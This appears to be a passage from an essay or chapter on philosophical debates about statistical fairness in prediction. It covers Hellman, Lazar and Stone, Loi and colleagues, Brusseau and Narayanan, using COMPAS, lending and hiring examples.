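Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, separates what a prediction gives us reason to believe from what it gives us reason to do. In one example, a woman finds a bat in her house, and a paediatrician recommends rabies shots for her baby. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. Hellman argues that predictive values bear mainly on belief, while fairness usually concerns action, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

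Societies weigh false positives against false negatives differently in different settings. Airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict black ones, they would be treating the races differently. Hellman suspects a similar difference in treatment when the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups.

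COMPAS's ratio is 1.51 for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Taken at face value, the first ratio implies that a false negative counts as one and a half times as bad as a false positive, and the second implies that a false positive counts as worse. Barenstein's correction of the data raises the ratios to 2.15 and 1.11, but the ratio for black defendants is still about twice the ratio for white defendants.

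(Hellman sometimes defines the ratio with counts and sometimes with rates, but for COMPAS the direction is the same.)

Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, offer a theory of why this balance would matter. They hold that fairness consists in how much a decision-maker cares about one group's members relative to another's, not in the outcomes each group gets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference in the ratio as prima facie evidence of unequal concern, which further evidence could override.

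#### The base-rate objection

Hellman accepts that base rates also move the ratio. Groups P and Q from the previous section, with their calibrated scores and single threshold, show how far:

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Base rate | FP | FN | FP/FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 60 people | 40 people | 56% | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Group Q | 40 people | 60 people | 44% | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |

The base rates differ by 12 points, as they do for COMPAS, and the ratios are slightly further apart than COMPAS's. The ratios differ because Group P has more people above the threshold, where false positives occur, and fewer below it, where false negatives occur, not because anyone weighed the mistakes differently for the two groups.

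A more direct sign of unequal concern would be a difference in how risky people have to be before the tool flags them. Among defendants with medium scores, just above the threshold, Flores and colleagues found a slightly higher rearrest rate for black defendants than for white defendants. If the tool had flagged black defendants at a lower level of risk, their rearrest rate should have been lower. This is only a rough check, because the medium band covers three scores.

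Hellman replies that an unequal ratio is still a reason to look harder at the base rates, because they may be wrong. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by citing arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

The base rates may also be accurate and still reflect an earlier injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them harms them a second time. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks it is a greater danger for racial groups in the United States than for randomly formed groups.

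Both concerns are reasonable, but they are about base rates, which an auditor can compare without calculating FP/FN. For Hellman, the ratio also shows how the difference affects people, which helps in deciding how much to spend on better data. The ratio can therefore justify an investigation, but it is poor evidence that anyone cares less about black defendants.

### Accuracy that somebody could have improved

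Hellman doubts that lower accuracy for one group is unfair in itself. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, for example, she asks whether its errors raise or lower the men's grades. Lazar and Stone, however, argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that worse predictions for an already disadvantaged group can deserve moral criticism regardless of how they are used.

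The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view as holding that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. Suppose a lender's model is right about 85% of white applicants and 75% of black applicants, and adding rent payments to the data would change these figures to 84% and 82%. A lender that knew this and kept the old model would be treating black applicants unfairly. Making the model less accurate for white applicants would also narrow the gap, but it would not address the unfairness, because black applicants would still lack the better predictions they could have had.

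The four counts can show that a model is less accurate for one group, but not whether a better model was possible. COMPAS was slightly less accurate for black defendants, so it meets the first part of the test. Whether a better model was possible is uncertain. Fleisher notes that models using only a few facts about age and criminal history are about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes up to 137 inputs. Adding more questions of the same sort might therefore do little to improve accuracy for black defendants, although a different kind of information might help.

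Whether a gap appears also depends on the accuracy measure. COMPAS shows no shortfall for black defendants if accuracy means its improvement over giving everyone in a group the same label.

### Choosing the denominator

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, use a moral claim to decide which rates to compare. They start with what would justify giving people different outcomes, which they call J, and what benefits or harms people, which they call U. G is a socially important group, such as a race or religion. Fairness then requires

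E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

The principle that separated the label from the toss in the coin rooms is that people with an equal claim must have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. It allows mistakes to fall unevenly on groups without social importance, such as people born on even dates and people born on odd dates.

In one case, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The payment is the benefit, and the fact that a child would otherwise leave justifies it. The city should therefore compare payment rates across races among children who would have left, and separately among those who would have stayed, which amounts to equalized odds.

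In another case, a company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race a Formula 1 car. Suppose that drivers who ignore a warning have a weaker claim to protection from a fatal crash. Survival is then the benefit, and the advice justifies differences in the chance of surviving. Drivers who got the same advice should have the same chance, so the relevant rates are the predictive values. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to make the example work, and that many real decisions may fit neither pattern.

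Their version of Long's marking example, with Buddhist and Muslim students, shows how much the choice can matter:

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| As that were correct | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| Bs that were correct | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |
| A papers that got an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
| B papers that got an A | 1 of 201 | 100 of 102 |

A grade is equally reliable for both religions, but nearly every Muslim student gets an A and nearly every Buddhist student gets a B, regardless of the quality of their papers. If quality is what justifies a grade, the last two rows are the ones to compare, and the marking is grossly unfair.

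Fleisher objects that even the right denominator is not a strict requirement. If the city deliberately gives more of the cash to black children to redress past wrongs, the error rates will differ, but Fleisher considers the programme fair. A defender of the principle could reply that past wrongs are then part of J. Fleisher finds such adjustments ad hoc, though it seems natural to count the city's reason for paying as part of what justifies the payment.

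Fleisher's other counterexample, in which the city pays every child, does not work. Both the true and false positive rates would be 100% in each group, which satisfies equalized odds.

### Telling the explanations apart

Whichever rates an auditor compares, a gap can have several causes, and the four counts alone seldom reveal which. Each of the usual explanations predicts something else that an auditor could measure:

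| Explanation | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The confidence interval, or the gap in new data | The interval includes zero, or the gap disappears |
| Different base rates | Outcomes at each score, and each group's average risk | The same score means the same risk, but one group's average is higher |
| Different spreads of risk | The full range of risks in each group | The averages match, but one group has more people near the threshold |
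| Weaker features for one group | Errors after adding features or data about that group | Its errors fall and the gap shrinks |
| Biased labels | A second record of the outcome, such as a survey | The gap changes greatly with the record used |
| Different thresholds | Outcomes of people just above each group's cut-off | One group's members get flagged at a lower risk |

An auditor can test the combined effect of base rates and spread on the gap by weighting people so that both groups have the same mix of scores. Groups P and Q had false positive rates of 27% and 14%. If the auditor weights group P to match group Q's mix, with 40 people at a score of 0.8 and 60 at 0.2, group P's rate also becomes 14%.

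Weighting by score, however, assumes that the scores are accurate. If poor features make safe people in one group look dangerous, or the police overlook crimes by people in the other group, the weighted comparison can hide the problem. The auditor still needs better features or a second record of the outcome to rule out these errors.

The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is far too large to be chance, and different cut-offs can't explain it, because ProPublica applied the same one to both races. Concordance was almost the same for both races, which gives little sign that the features were less predictive for either. But concordance also depends on how widely risks are spread, so similar values don't rule out a difference in the features.

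Base rates could account for much of the gap. In the example of groups P and Q, the same 12-point difference in base rates makes one false positive rate 1.91 times the other, the same ratio as for COMPAS. The match is partly coincidence, since COMPAS is a much weaker predictor than the invented score, but the example shows that a ratio of 1.91 can arise without biased labels or separate thresholds. The COMPAS labels could still be biased, because the Broward County file records arrests rather than crimes.

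Decision-makers can also apply different thresholds after the tool has produced its score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail when the defendant was black. An audit of the scores alone would not detect this difference.

### The case against statistical fairness

Brusseau (2025), in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, wants researchers to abandon statistical fairness and delete their work on it. Following Aristotle, he defines fairness as treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their differences. In his view, researchers in statistical fairness start with an equation and call whatever satisfies it fair. They also start with fixed groups, when he thinks fairness should begin with individuals.

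Brusseau gives a good example of why equal rates should not be a requirement. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a screening tool may give women many more false alarms. A clinic could equalise the rates by deliberately misdiagnosing men. Nobody should want that, and an auditor who treats a gap only as evidence has no reason to ask for it.

His explanation of COMPAS is mistaken. He says that black defendants were twice as likely to be misclassified because there were twice as many of them in the high-risk group, and compares this to an employer who rejects more men because more men apply. That would explain a difference in counts, but a larger group does not have a higher false positive rate just because it is larger. His account does not explain why, among defendants with no new arrest, the tool flagged a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants.

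Brusseau also objects that each criterion reflects one party's interests and leaves out everyone else's. A court that frees borderline defendants to avoid false positives will expose more people to crime. This is a fair warning against relying on one rate and a reason to publish all four counts. Hellman discusses Aziz Huq's broader proposal to judge a tool by whether it does black people as a whole, including victims of crime, more good than harm. She rejects it because she thinks the relevant comparison is between the people the tool scores.

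Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that sorts the criteria into independence, separation and sufficiency, but now argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Those outcomes depend on the organisation that uses the algorithm.

In Kentucky, for example, white defendants benefited more than black defendants when courts introduced risk assessments. Megan Stevenson found that the reason was a difference between counties, not the tool itself, and no confusion matrix for the risk scores could have shown this. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas, while within the same county the release rates of both races rose by similar amounts.

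Narayanan also thinks comparing groups distracts from harms that affect everyone. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed a bias audit, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial gap, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed.

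#### What defenders of auditing can say

Narayanan grants that fairness metrics can be useful diagnostics, as long as nobody treats them as constraints. He also credits public scrutiny with some changes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding it was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool amid concern that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. An auditor who accepts the evidence account can agree with most of this, because on that account a gap is a starting point for investigation.

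An auditor can also apply these measures to a judge's decisions, by putting each decision in place of the tool's prediction and counting who was jailed and who was released. The Kentucky study compared changes in release rates by race, first across the state and then within counties. It shows the value of comparing the decisions that affect people and breaking the results down by who made them. The full matrix is harder to complete for decisions because the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing.

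The complaint about hiring software is partly about incomplete audits. Software that scores applicants at random will select from each group at roughly the same rate, so it can pass an audit of selection rates alone. If data on later job performance were also available for a sample of applicants hired without regard to their scores, the auditor would find that the true and false positive rates were about equal, and it would be obvious that the software could not tell good candidates from bad ones.
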